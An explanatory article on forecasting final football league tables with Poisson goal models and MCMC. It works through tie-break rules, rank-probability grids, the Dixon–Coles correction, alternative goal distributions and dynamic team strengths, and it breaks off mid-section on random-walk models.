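# Forecasting final football league tables with Poisson goal models fitted by MCMC

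## League tables and what a forecast of one contains

A football league ranks its clubs by the points they collect over a season. A forecast of the final table gives each club a probability of finishing in each place. One well-established way to produce this forecast uses a Poisson goal model, which treats the number of goals a team scores in a match as a random count whose average depends on the two teams' strengths and which of them is at home. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods for drawing random samples from complicated probability distributions, uses past scores to generate thousands of plausible sets of strengths. A computer then simulates the remaining fixtures with each set. A club's forecast probability of finishing fourth is the share of these simulated seasons in which it finishes fourth.

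### The competition

The English Premier League is a frequent test case. Its twenty clubs play each other twice between August and May, once at each club's ground, so each club plays 38 matches and the league has 380. A win earns three points, a draw one and a defeat none. Goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separates clubs that finish level on points, followed by goals scored, points in the matches between the tied clubs, and away goals in those matches. If clubs are still tied and the tie affects the title, European qualification or relegation, they may meet in a play-off at a neutral ground, though according to the Premier League this has never happened. Goal difference decided the title in 2011/12, when Manchester City and Manchester United finished level on points and City's goal difference was better by eight.

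Positions below first also matter. The bottom three clubs drop into the Championship, the second tier. The top four enter the next season's Champions League, Europe's leading club competition, and in both 2024/25 and 2025/26 fifth place also qualified because of English clubs' results in Europe. Lower European places can depend on the domestic cups. Brighton qualified from eighth in 2025/26 because Manchester City had won both cups and did not need the European places that came with them. A simulation of the league alone therefore gives a club's chance of finishing eighth, but not strictly its chance of playing in Europe.

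Other competitions break ties differently, so anyone simulating a season has to program the right rule. *How to avoid uncompetitive games?* (2022) distinguishes two basic approaches, goal difference and head-to-head records, and notes that FIFA applies goal difference first while UEFA usually prefers head-to-head records. Germany's Bundesliga starts with goal difference, according to Goal's guide to tie-breaks, whereas Spain's La Liga starts with the matches between the tied clubs. Italy's Serie A also uses head-to-head records first for most places, but Yardbarker reports that it requires a play-off when the title or relegation is at stake.

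### The grid of rank probabilities

In April 2020 the French top division, Ligue 1, abandoned its season because of the pandemic, when each club had ten or eleven of its 38 matches left. The league ranked the clubs by points per match. In *The Probabilistic Final Standing Calculator*, Van Eetvelde, Hvattum and Ley (2021) instead fitted a Poisson model to the matches already played and simulated the missing ones 100,000 times. The table below gives their results for five of the 20 clubs as rounded percentages, with each club's average finishing place in the last column.

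| Club | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th or lower | Expected place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Saint-Germain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Marseille | 0 | 77 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.28 |
| Rennes | 0 | 12 | 41 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.55 |
| Lille | 0 | 11 | 37 | 39 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3.62 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 18 | 13 | 25 | 6.52 |

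The full grid has 20 rows and 20 columns, giving 400 rank probabilities. Each row sums to 1 because a club must finish somewhere, and each column sums to 1 because exactly one club occupies each place in every simulated season. The 77, 12 and 11 per cent under second place make up that whole column. *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Ley and colleagues, 2019) gives a general definition that also covers competitions with shared places. At the 2018 World Cup, for example, 16 of the 32 teams went out in the group stage, so the probabilities for that category must sum to 16.

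Lyon's row shows why the club felt unfairly treated. Lyon was seventh when the season stopped, but the model rated it the second-strongest team in France because nearly all its defeats had been by a single goal. Its most likely final position was fifth.

Newspapers and broadcasters more often lead with a single predicted order. Sky Sports did so for the 2026/27 Premier League, using 10,000 simulations that accounted for past performance, transfers and betting odds. Nottingham Forest are 17th in its order, the last safe place, and Coventry are 18th, which means relegation, but Sky gave both clubs the same probability of relegation, 43.1 per cent. Ipswich are also in the relegation places, although Sky put their probability of relegation at 47.5 per cent, which makes them slightly more likely to stay up than to go down.

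Expected points, the average total across the simulated seasons, are more informative than a predicted order but don't show how much the totals vary. Sky gave Arsenal 85.2 expected points, nearly four more than Manchester City, and put their title chances at 50.6 and 27.5 per cent. Sports Illustrated reported that at Christmas 2025 the data company Opta had Arsenal on 82.46 and City on 76.79, with title chances of 68.7 and 24.4 per cent. Opta's gap in expected points was about two points wider than Sky's, but its gap in title chances was nearly twice as large, presumably in part because fewer matches remained by Christmas and the final totals had less room to differ from the averages.

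An expected place has the same defect. A club certain to finish third and a club equally likely to finish first or fifth both have an expected place of 3. This hardly matters for some purposes, but others, such as dividing prize money, require the whole row of probabilities. Van Eetvelde and colleagues suggest that a league which stops early could rank clubs by expected place and then adjust their prize money through a compensation fund. Marseille would receive the prize for second and pay back 18 per cent of the difference between second and third prize, plus 5 per cent of the difference between second and fourth.

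The grid is much more concentrated when little of the season remains. Paris Saint-Germain's probability of winning the title rounded to 100 per cent. By contrast, the pre-season forecast for the 2012/13 Premier League in *RMCMC* (Lau and Gandy, 2013) gave Arsenal an 8 per cent chance of finishing first, 14 per cent second and 17 per cent third.

### Goals as Poisson counts

The Poisson distribution describes how many times something happens when occurrences are independent and come at a steady average rate. Write λ for a team's scoring rate, meaning its expected number of goals in one particular match. The probability that the team scores exactly *k* goals is then

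$$P(X = k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

where *e* is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k* (with 0! equal to 1).

Lau and Gandy estimate that when two equally strong Premier League clubs meet, the home team scores 1.446 goals on average and the away team about 1.03. Under the Poisson formula, the probability that the home team scores exactly twice is 1.446² × 0.2355 ÷ 2, or 24.6 per cent. The probability that it scores no goals is 23.6 per cent, one goal 34.1 per cent, three goals 11.9 per cent, and four or more 5.9 per cent.

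The number of goals varies a lot even though the team's strength is assumed to be known exactly. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation here is 1.2 goals, only a little below the scoring rate. Calculating the away team's goal probabilities in the same way, and treating the two counts as independent, gives a home win about 47 per cent of the time, a draw 26 and an away win 27. The full model determines how a club's strength and its opponent's combine to set the scoring rate λ, and the Poisson formula then gives the probability of each number of goals.

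### Prior, likelihood, posterior and MCMC

Nobody observes a club's strength directly, so Bayesian statistics represents it with a probability distribution. The distribution chosen before looking at the results is called the prior. A prior can contain real information, such as that newly promoted clubs tend to be weak, or almost none. For the first season in their data, Lau and Gandy used a flat prior on strengths, which favours no value over any other.

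The likelihood of a given set of strengths is the probability of the scores that occurred if those strengths were correct. Suppose a team scores three goals. The probability of that is 11.9 per cent with a scoring rate of 1.446 and 21.4 per cent with a rate of 2.5, so this result supports the higher rate by a factor of about 1.8. The likelihood for a season is the product of the probabilities of all its scores.

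The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the total probability is 1. It is the distribution of the strengths given the results, and its width, which measures the remaining uncertainty, matters as much as its centre. After seven seasons of results, Lau and Gandy's estimate of 1.446 goals for the home team had a 95 per cent range of only 1.406 to 1.497, because every match in the league provides evidence about it. A single club plays only 38 matches a season, so its strength remains much less certain.

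With 20 clubs there is no convenient formula for the posterior, so MCMC samples from it. It moves step by step through possible values of the strengths and, over a long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each set of values it records is a posterior draw, which includes the strengths of every club and the home advantage. If a club's strength varies little across the draws, the results have determined it fairly precisely.

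### From past scores to final places

MCMC draws the team strengths from their posterior distribution given past scores. Each draw sets a scoring rate for both teams in every remaining match, and these rates determine the probability of every score. A season is simulated by picking a score for each match at random according to these probabilities, then adding the points and goals to the current table. Lau and Gandy simulate one season per draw and count how often each club finishes in each place. *Bayesian models for prediction of the set-difference in volleyball* (2019) credits Lee with introducing this kind of simulation in 1997, and Karlis and Ntzoufras with applying it to Bayesian models in 2008.

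To produce the Ligue 1 grid above, Van Eetvelde and colleagues found the one set of team strengths that maximised the likelihood and used it in all 100,000 simulations. Statisticians call this a plug-in forecast, and it ignores the possibility that the estimate is wrong. Such an error would not average out over the remaining matches, since a club that is better than its estimate is better in all of them. *League Table Predictor*, a public website covering the English divisions, allows for this uncertainty by drawing a strength for each team at random and holding it fixed for the rest of the simulated season.

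Tie-breaks are one reason to model goals, even though points depend only on who wins. *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation* (2026) simulates a win, draw or defeat for each remaining match, which is enough to award points but gives no goal difference. *League Table Predictor* separates clubs level on points at random. When Van Eetvelde and colleagues ran a rival model that forecast only results, they had to make up the scores, giving losers no goals, winners one to three, and each side one in a draw. A Poisson goal model generates a score for every match, so the league's actual tie-break rules can be applied.

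### What can test such a forecast

One season's final table is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Ekstrøm and colleagues give the example of a forecast that made Germany favourites for the 2018 World Cup with a probability of 13.5 per cent. Germany went out in the group stage, which made the forecast look wrong, but it had put the chance of Germany not winning at 86.5 per cent.

If Arsenal win the 2026/27 title, the result would favour Sky's forecast of 50.6 per cent over a rival forecast of 40 per cent by a factor of less than 1.3, which is almost no evidence. Title results also accumulate slowly, and the Premier League has completed only 34 seasons.

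A full league table holds more information than the name of the champion, but less than its 20 places suggest, because one club can only rise if another falls. The places are also very uncertain. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) simulated the 2010/11 Premier League 10,000 times, and only Manchester United finished in their actual place in more than half the simulations. For most clubs, the middle half of the simulated finishes covered five or more places. A forecast this broad is compatible with a great many final tables, but it can still give a low probability to what happens. It gave Arsenal a very high chance of finishing in the top three, and they came fourth.

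Checking a forecast early in the season does not help much either. After 14 matches of the 2026/27 season, Manchester United, whom Sky had tipped for fourth, were 19th, and Hull, whom it had given an 81.6 per cent chance of relegation in August, were ninth. Both positions could still change. According to the Premier League, at least one club moved eight or more places between the tenth round and the last in all but five seasons this century.

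Weekly forecasts of one season provide less evidence than the same number of forecasts for different seasons, because they all share one outcome. Lau and Gandy checked 178 weekly rounds of forecasts, but these covered only five seasons and so five final tables. Using several leagues is better because each adds a final table every season. *Combining historical data and bookmakers' odds in modelling football scores* (2018) compared place probabilities with actual finishes in England, Germany, Italy and Spain, which gives four tables for 2016/17 alone.

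Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. Some simulate a completed season from the fitted model and compare the simulated tables with the real one. This can expose a model that describes the league badly, but it is a weak test of forecasting because the model was fitted to the same results. Scoring individual match forecasts against bookmakers' odds provides 380 outcomes a season and a demanding benchmark, but it tests forecasts of matches, not tables. Van Eetvelde and colleagues took 15 completed league seasons, hid the results after a given round, and forecast the rest of each season. The most direct test compares forecasts of the final table with those from betting markets, pundits and simple rules such as repeating last year's order, but each league supplies only one new table a year.

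## How team strengths become goals and results

A Poisson goal model needs a scoring rate for each team in each match. *Modelling association football scores* (Maher, 1982) introduced the standard method for setting these rates, which gives every club its own attack and defence parameters. Earlier researchers had rejected the Poisson distribution for football in favour of the negative binomial, which allows more spread. Maher found that with separate parameters for each club, two independent Poisson distributions described the scores reasonably accurately. Some small systematic differences remained, and statisticians have since proposed ways to correct them.

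### The scoring-rate equation

Suppose club *i* plays at home to club *j*. In its usual form the model is

$$\log \lambda_{\text{home}} = \mu + h + a_i + d_j$$

$$\log \lambda_{\text{away}} = \mu + a_j + d_i$$

Here *a* is a club's attack strength, *d* its defensive weakness, *h* the home advantage, and μ an intercept that sets the general level of scoring. A larger *d* means more goals conceded, so the best defences have negative values of *d*. Given the two rates, the model treats the teams' goals as independent Poisson counts.

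The model adds strengths and weaknesses on a natural log scale because a scoring rate must be positive. Their sum can be negative, but its exponential is always positive. The log scale also makes the effects multiply. Lee (1997), in *Modeling Scores in the Premier League*, fitted the model to the 380 matches of 1995/96 and found that Manchester United's attack multiplied a scoring rate by 1.50. At home to Bolton, who had one of the two weakest defences, an average attack would be expected to score 2.11 goals and United's 3.17. At home to Arsenal, who had the best defence, the figures are 0.96 and 1.44. United's attack therefore adds about one goal against Bolton and about half a goal against Arsenal, which seems realistic.

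An effect of 0.1 multiplies a scoring rate by e^0.1, or 1.105. Small effects are therefore close to the percentage change in goals, but larger effects understate it. United's effect of 0.40, for example, means about 50 per cent more goals. For an average club in Lee's season, raising the attack strength by 0.1 adds about 0.13 goals a match, which comes to five goals and roughly 3.5 points over the season.

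No set of scores can determine all the parameters in the equation as it stands. Adding 0.2 to every club's attack strength and subtracting 0.2 from μ leaves every scoring rate unchanged. The results can therefore show how much better one attack is than another, but not where zero lies on the scale. Modellers usually require the attack strengths to sum to zero across the league, and likewise the defensive weaknesses, so that zero means an average club.

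Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, leaves out the intercept μ in a model of Italy's Serie A, and so needs only one constraint, on the attack strengths. A defence parameter of zero then no longer means an average defence. Pitcan points out that giving a promoted club zero for both parameters would credit it with a better defence than the average club's.

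Home advantage, *h*, is one number for the whole league, and it has shrunk. Lee's estimate of 0.3518 means that home teams scored 42 per cent more than their opponents, other things being equal. Nolan, Barreto-Souza and colleagues (2026) report in *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence* that home teams in the 2023/24 Premier League averaged 1.80 goals and away teams 1.48, a difference of 22 per cent. In 2020/21, when the pandemic kept most crowds out, the averages were 1.35 and 1.34. In Serie A, Pitcan found that the ratio of home to away goals fell from 1.38 in 2007–13 to 1.14 in 2023–26. A forecaster who fits *h* to decades of old results will therefore overrate every home team.

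### Manchester United against Arsenal, 1995/96

Lee's estimates for this match are an intercept of 0.0165, a home advantage of 0.3518, an attack strength of 0.4041 for United and a defensive weakness of −0.4075 for Arsenal. They sum to 0.3649, and the exponential of that sum is, up to rounding, Lee's scoring rate of 1.4405 for United. United's attack and Arsenal's defence almost cancel, so the rate is close to that of an average home team against an average visitor.

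For Arsenal, the intercept is the same and there is no home advantage. Arsenal's attack strength is 0.0014 and United's defensive weakness is −0.2921. The terms sum to −0.2742, which gives a scoring rate of 0.7602.

The Poisson formula gives a probability of 0.341 that United score exactly once and 0.468 that Arsenal fail to score. The two counts are independent in the model, so the probability of a 1–0 United win is the product, 0.160. Repeating this for every pair of scores gives the grid below, in per cent.

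| | Arsenal 0 | Arsenal 1 | Arsenal 2 | Arsenal 3 | Arsenal 4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United 0** | 11.1 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **United 1** | 16.0 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| **United 2** | 11.5 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **United 3** | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **United 4+** | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The probabilities on the diagonal, where the scores are level, add up to a .27 chance of a draw. Those below it add up to a .53 chance of a United win, and those above it to a .20 chance of an Arsenal win. These match the probabilities Lee reports. United's expected points from the match are therefore 1.87 and Arsenal's are 0.86. The total is 2.73 rather than 3 because the teams share only two points when they draw.

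At Arsenal's ground the same parameters give rates of 1.08 for Arsenal and 1.01 for United. The probabilities become .37 for a home win, .30 for a draw and .33 for an away win. Lee calculated such probabilities for all 380 fixtures and used them to simulate the season.

### One strength per club

Some forecasters make do with a single number for each club. Lau and Gandy give club *i* a strength $x_i$ and set the rates at

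$$\lambda_{\text{home}} = \lambda_H \exp(x_i - x_j), \qquad \lambda_{\text{away}} = \lambda_A \exp(x_j - x_i)$$

where λH and λA are the rates for equally strong clubs, 1.446 and 1.03. This is the standard equation with each club's defensive weakness forced to equal minus its attack strength. The model that Van Eetvelde and colleagues used for the unfinished Ligue 1 season has the same structure. It halves the number of club parameters, which helps when there are few results to learn from.

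The drawback is that a good club has to be equally good in attack and defence. Multiplying the two teams' scoring rates cancels their strengths, so the product is about 1.49 in every league match. With Lee's separate attack and defence parameters, the product is 1.10 for United against Arsenal and 3.05 for Wimbledon at home to Bolton.

Blackburn and Tottenham both finished 1995/96 on 61 points, Blackburn with a strong attack (0.24) and an average defence (−0.01), Tottenham with an average attack (0.03) and a strong defence (−0.23). A model with a single strength per team would treat them as practically identical. With separate attack and defence parameters, Tottenham draw 26 per cent of home matches against an average opponent and Blackburn 23 per cent, because low-scoring matches end level more often. Tottenham actually drew 13 matches that season and Blackburn seven. The model accounts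 for only one or two of the six extra draws, so most of the gap must be luck, but the model gets the direction right. Using a single strength probably makes points forecasts only slightly worse, but it matters more for goal difference and goals scored, and so for tie-breaks.

### Do the Poisson assumptions hold?

The model makes two strong assumptions about any given match: that the variance of a team's goals equals their mean, and that the two teams' goals are independent. In *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction*, Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and Torelli (2026) checked these assumptions against data from the Bundesliga, the Premier League and La Liga for the 2020/21 to 2024/25 seasons.

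The variance-to-mean ratio of goals was above 1 in some leagues and seasons. It exceeded 1.2 in the Bundesliga and in the earliest of the Premier League seasons, but stayed close to 1 in La Liga. In some seasons, simulations from a fitted independent Poisson model produced a smaller share of draws than the real matches. Home and away goals were mostly negatively correlated, especially in Germany and England.

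The variance ratios and the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each one pools matches between very different clubs. When United play Bolton, one scoring rate is high and the other low. Pooling that match with the return fixture and with matches between equal teams makes home and away scores negatively correlated, even if the two teams' goals are independent within each match. Mixing different scoring rates also makes the pooled variance exceed the mean.

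If every match of 1995/96 consisted of two independent Poisson counts at Lee's rates, a rough calculation gives a pooled variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.17 for home goals and 1.12 for away goals, and a correlation of about −0.06 between the two scores. These figures are slightly too large in magnitude because estimated strengths are more spread out than true ones. A pooled ratio of 1.2 is therefore little reason to doubt the Poisson model. The same reasoning may explain why authors before Maher preferred the negative binomial, since a mixture of Poisson counts with different rates closely resembles a negative binomial distribution.

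Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni (2021), in *On the dependence in football match outcomes*, measured a correlation of −0.085 between the two teams' goals over 9,130 matches in Europe's five biggest leagues from 2014 to 2019. With so many matches, this cannot be chance. But they warn that it is a correlation across all clubs, whereas a forecaster needs the dependence within one pairing. Nobody can measure that directly, because each fixture takes place once a season and the clubs change in between. It could even be positive, for instance if a strong side that is winning comfortably saves its energy for a harder match.

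Nolan and colleagues estimated the dependence between home and away goals with a model that allows it to be positive or negative. In 1,140 Premier League matches, the expected number of away goals fell by about 10 per cent with each extra home goal. They suggest that teams protecting a lead may stifle their opponents. However, their model includes attendance and fouls but not club strengths, a limitation they acknowledge. Lee's club strengths would produce a fall of around 6 per cent even with no dependence between the two scores. Some negative dependence may remain, but these figures don't show how much.

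Lee tested the 380 scores of 1995/96 for independence and found no evidence against it (p = .28). But a test on a single season would often miss a true correlation of −0.085, which is only about 1.7 standard errors from zero with 380 matches.

The shortage of draws is a more serious finding. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues compared real draws with draws simulated from a model that already included the clubs' strengths, so differences between clubs cannot explain the gap. The finding is also old. According to *Stochastic modelling of football matches* (2023), Maher's data contained 129 draws in 462 matches (27.9 per cent), while the independent model predicted 113 (24.5 per cent). That gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive by itself.

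Models that assume independence don't always predict too few draws. *Predicting Qualification Thresholds in the UEFA Champions League and Europa League* (2025) reports that recent Champions League seasons had fewer draws than independence implies. Draw rates also differ a good deal between leagues. Pitcan found that 26.2 per cent of matches were draws over 19 Serie A seasons, while the share was about 21 per cent in the three Premier League seasons that Nolan and colleagues studied.

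### The Dixon–Coles correction

The best-known repair comes from Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, who fitted their model to English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995. They found more 0–0 and 1–1 draws than independence predicts. Their remedy multiplies the independent probability of each score by a factor τ, which differs from 1 for only four scores:

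$$\tau(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda_{\text{home}}\lambda_{\text{away}}\,\rho & \text{for } 0\text{–}0 \\ 1 + \lambda_{\text{home}}\,\rho & \text{for } 0\text{–}1 \\ 1 + \lambda_{\text{away}}\,\rho & \text{for } 1\text{–}0 \\ 1 - \rho & \text{for } 1\text{–}1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Setting ρ = 0 gives the independent model. A negative ρ moves probability from 1–0 and 0–1 to 0–0 and 1–1. A positive ρ does the reverse, which would be needed to fit recent Champions League results. ρ has to stay within limits that depend on the scoring rates, or some probabilities would be negative.

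Multiplying each factor by the probability it adjusts shows that all four scores' probabilities change by the same amount, the size of ρ times the independent probability of 1–1. *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) uses ρ = −0.060. For United against Arsenal, that moves 0.06 × 12.1, or 0.73 percentage points, out of each of 1–0 and 0–1 and into each of 0–0 and 1–1. The chance of a draw rises from 27.0 to 28.4 per cent. The probability that either team scores a given number of goals stays the same, because the gains and losses cancel in every row and column of the grid.

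Pitcan shows that if the factors for 0–1 and 1–0 are swapped, the probabilities no longer sum to 100 per cent, and the error grows with the square of the difference between the rates. In the United match they would sum to 99.7 per cent. Rescaling the grid to 100 per cent would hide the mistake.

The correction leaves every other score unchanged, which Petretta and colleagues think is too restrictive. In their 9,130 matches, 4–0 was 21 per cent more common than independence implies and 0–4 was 40 per cent more common. But these frequencies are again pooled across matches, so the excess may come from mismatches between strong and weak clubs, which produce heavy wins. Michels, Ötting and Karlis (2023), in *Extending the Dixon and Coles model*, found a similar excess of 2–0 and 3–0 results in women's football, where 0–0 was much rarer than independence implies. They showed that the four-score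 correction belongs to the larger Sarmanov family of distributions, in which the same balancing method can shift probability among any number of scores.

### Other distributions for goals

The bivariate Poisson adds draws by a different route. It builds each score from two parts, a count of the team's own and a count that both teams share:

$$X = Z_1 + Z_0, \qquad Y = Z_2 + Z_0$$

The three *Z*s are independent Poisson counts. Shared goals cancel in the goal difference, which leaves fewer separate goals to break a tie. If United and Arsenal have a shared rate of 0.1, and their own rates are reduced to keep the expected scores the same, the chance of a draw rises to 28.4 per cent, the same as with the Dixon–Coles correction. In Maher's data, a bivariate version with a correlation of 0.2 raised the expected number of draws from 113 to 126, close to the actual 129. Van Eetvelde and colleagues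 use this distribution with one shared rate for every match, because earlier work had found that letting the shared rate depend on the teams made forecasts worse.

In the bivariate Poisson, the covariance between the two scores equals the rate of the shared count, which cannot be negative. The model therefore cannot represent teams whose goals suppress each other's. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues dropped it for this reason when they saw mostly negative correlations. That was a sensible precaution, but the correlations do not quite show that the model was unsuitable. If club strengths differ enough, a bivariate Poisson with a small shared count can still produce a negative correlation across a whole season. It cannot produce negative dependence between the scores of two given clubs, but that dependence has not been measured. The conditional model of Nolan and colleagues can represent it, because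 the model draws the home score first and then lets each home goal scale the away team's rate up or down.

If goals vary more than the Poisson model allows, the negative binomial is the natural replacement. It keeps the scoring rate λ as its mean but has variance λ + λ²/γ, where a smaller γ means more spread. Setting γ to 7.5 gives United a variance-to-mean ratio of about 1.2. This makes both scoring no goals and scoring many more likely, but the chance of a draw rises only from 27.0 to 27.2 per cent, so a model that predicts too few draws needs a different correction.

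The Skellam distribution drops the separate scores and models the goal difference *Z* directly, as the difference between two Poisson counts:

$$P(Z = z) = e^{-(\lambda_{\text{home}} + \lambda_{\text{away}})} \left(\frac{\lambda_{\text{home}}}{\lambda_{\text{away}}}\right)^{z/2} I_{|z|}\!\left(2\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{home}}\lambda_{\text{away}}}\right)$$

where *I* is a standard mathematical function, the modified Bessel function. Its attraction is that any goals the teams share cancel out, so nobody has to decide how large the shared part is. It doesn't add draws by itself, and for that there is a zero-inflated version. With probability ω this declares the match a draw outright, and otherwise it uses the Skellam probabilities. For a league table the drawback is that a goal difference is not a score, so the simulation cannot separate clubs by goals scored.

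| Distribution | Fault it addresses | Chance of a draw, United v Arsenal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | None | 27.0 |
| Dixon–Coles, ρ = −0.06 | Too few 0–0 and 1–1 draws | 28.4 |
| Bivariate Poisson, shared rate 0.1 | Too few draws, positive dependence | 28.4 |
| Negative binomial, γ = 7.5 | Variance above the mean | 27.2 |
| Skellam | Unknown number of shared goals | 27.0 |
| Zero-inflated Skellam, ω = 0.02 | Too few draws | 28.4 |

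Macrì-Demartino and colleagues tried all of these except the bivariate Poisson, and which one forecast best depended on the league and the season.

### What a wrong draw rate does to points totals

A match produces three points if one team wins and two if it is drawn, so a model that predicts too few draws predicts too many points. Each missing percentage point of draws adds 3.8 points to a 380-match season, or 0.19 per club. Even Maher's shortfall of 3.5 percentage points would inflate the average club's total by only about 0.7 points. Since every club gains a similar amount, the order of the table barely changes, but a forecast of the points needed to avoid relegation would be slightly too high.

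The order of the table is more sensitive to which results the added draws replace. The Dixon–Coles correction moves equal amounts of probability to draws from narrow home wins and narrow away wins, so both teams' expected points fall by the same amount, whichever team is stronger. The zero-inflated Skellam model reduces the probability of every win in proportion to its size, so most of the probability moved to draws comes from the favourite's wins.

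Suppose a favourite has a 75 per cent chance of winning, a 15 per cent chance of drawing and a 10 per cent chance of losing. Adding three percentage points of draws in this proportional way lowers the favourite's expected points by 0.05 and raises the underdog's by 0.02. Over a season, a club that was such a favourite in every match would lose nearly two points, which can be enough to decide a title, while a club that was always the underdog would gain 0.7. In practice these changes would be smaller, because refitting the model with extra draws would also change the estimated strengths.

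More draws also slightly reduce the spread of a club's points total. For a club whose every match is an even contest, raising the draw rate from 25 to 28 per cent lowers the standard deviation of its final total from 8.1 points to 8.0. An error of 0.1 in the club's attack strength would move its expected total by about 3.5 points, so the forecast of the final table depends more on accurate strengths than on the choice of goal distribution.

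## Changing strengths and newly promoted clubs

When a season begins in August, the model has no results from it, so every club's starting strength comes from the prior. Most of the information in the prior comes from earlier seasons, before the summer's transfers, and three of the 20 clubs were not in the division the year before. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much weight to give last season's results and what to assume about the promoted clubs.

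### Hierarchical priors and shrinkage

Even a full season leaves a club's strengths uncertain. Baio and Blangiardo (2009), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for the Prediction of Football Results*, estimated Milan's attack strength in the 1991/92 Serie A at 0.52, with a 95 per cent range from 0.28 to 0.75. After 34 matches, that range corresponded to scoring between 32 and 111 per cent more goals than an average attack.

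A hierarchical prior reduces this uncertainty by using the other clubs' results. It treats all the attack strengths as draws from one common distribution, and all the defensive weaknesses as draws from another:

$$a_i \sim N(m_a, s_a^2), \qquad d_i \sim N(m_d, s_d^2)$$

The model estimates the means and variances of these distributions along with the other parameters. If attacks in the league differ little, *s*ₐ is small, and the model attributes more of an unusually high goal total to luck. Each estimate moves towards the league average, an effect called shrinkage. Roughly, the model multiplies a club's raw estimate by *s*ₐ²/(*s*ₐ² + *e*²), where *e* is the estimate's standard error.

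If a club scores 70 goals in 38 matches, its raw attack strength is 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.12. With *s*ₐ set to 0.2, the estimate shrinks to 0.29. After only ten matches at the same scoring rate, the standard error would be 0.23 and the estimate would shrink to 0.17. Shrinkage is strongest early in the season, when a few odd results could otherwise distort the forecast.

In Baio and Blangiardo's simulation of the 2005/06 Serie A season, points totals at the top and bottom of the table moved toward the middle. Juventus finished with 91 points, but their median simulated total was 76. Last-placed Treviso had 21 points and a simulated median of 35. For mid-table clubs, the medians were close to the actual totals. Chievo had 54 points and a median of 55, and Livorno had 49 and a median of 48.

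Shrinkage accounts for only about half of the two large gaps. Juventus scored 71 goals and conceded 24, which would normally earn about 84 points by a rough Poisson calculation. Treviso scored 24 and conceded 56, which would normally earn about 28. Juventus won more points than these estimates and Treviso fewer, so no goal model should be expected to reproduce their totals.

Baio and Blangiardo (2010), in *Bayesian hierarchical model for the prediction of football results*, concluded that a single common prior overshrinks, pulling the best and worst clubs too far towards the middle. This happens because a normal distribution that suits the many ordinary clubs makes a club as strong as Juventus very improbable. They instead use a mixture model, in which each club belongs, with some probability, to one of several groups, such as strong, average and weak clubs, and each group has its own mean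 and spread. The estimate for a very good club then shrinks towards other good clubs instead of towards the whole league.

The mixture fitted the observed results better, as Baio and Blangiardo (2018) note in a later summary. A better forecast would be stronger evidence, since a model can also fit better by treating a lucky season as real strength.

### Down-weighting old matches

A hierarchical prior still assumes that strengths stay fixed over the data. With one season of results this is tolerable, but with five it is not. The simplest repair, which Dixon and Coles introduced, keeps the static model and gives old matches less weight. A match played *t* days ago contributes to the log-likelihood with weight

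$$w(t) = e^{-\xi t}$$

With a decay rate of ξ = 0.002 per day, for example, a match from a year ago counts 48 per cent as much as one played today, and a match from two years ago counts 23 per cent as much.

The forecaster has to choose ξ by trying several values and comparing forecasts, because maximum likelihood cannot estimate it. Koopman and Lit (2017) explain in *Forecasting Football Match Results in National League Competitions* that every match adds a negative number to the log-likelihood, so the total is highest when all the weights are zero and the model ignores every match.

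Ridall, Titman and Pettitt, in *Bayesian state-space models for the modelling and prediction of the results of English Premier League football*, also object that down-weighting still assumes one fixed strength per club, so if club A beats club B, the result also changes the estimate for any club C that has played either of them. Their own model lets strengths change over time, and a match changes only the estimates for the two clubs that played it, but this is because they use an approximation that updates each club separately. A model with changing strengths, fitted in full, would also revise its estimate for C. That is reasonable, because if C drew with B last week, say, and B turns out to be better than it looked, the draw was a better result for C than it seemed.

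A bigger drawback of down-weighting past results for season forecasts is that it does not estimate how much a club may change between now and May.

### Random walks

A dynamic model does contain one. Owen (2011), in *Dynamic Bayesian forecasting models of football match outcomes*, lets each club's strengths follow a random walk, in which every round's value equals the previous one plus a random change:

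$$a_{i,t} \sim N(a_{i,t-1}, \sigma^2), \qquad d_{i,t} \sim N(d_{i,t-1}, \sigma^2)$$

The variance σ² is the same for every club and for attack and defence. If it is zero, the model is static, and if it is large, the estimated strengths depend mostly on recent results.

Owen tested the model on three Scottish Premier League seasons, and it forecast the next round better than the static version in all three. For 2003/04 the best forecasts came from a variance of 0.003 to 0.004, which means a scoring rate typically changes by about 6 per cent from one round to the next. When Owen estimated the variance from the results instead, it fell to about 0.001 by the end of each season.

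Celtic's 2003/04 season shows the benefit and the danger of letting team strengths change over time. Celtic scored 98 goals in the first 32 rounds, which secured the title, and only seven in the last six matches. Owen's random walk model lowered their attack strength much faster than the static model did. This probably improved the forecasts for the remaining matches, but Celtic may have scored less because they had nothing left to play for, not because they had become a worse team. Owen avoided carrying the slump into the next season by fitting a static model to all of 2003/04 and using its estimates as the prior for the start of 2004/05. Celtic's attack strength began that season at 0.667, higher than a year earlier.

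Rue and Salvesen had proposed a continuous-time version in 2000. In Owen's account of it, the variance of the change grows with the number of days between matches:

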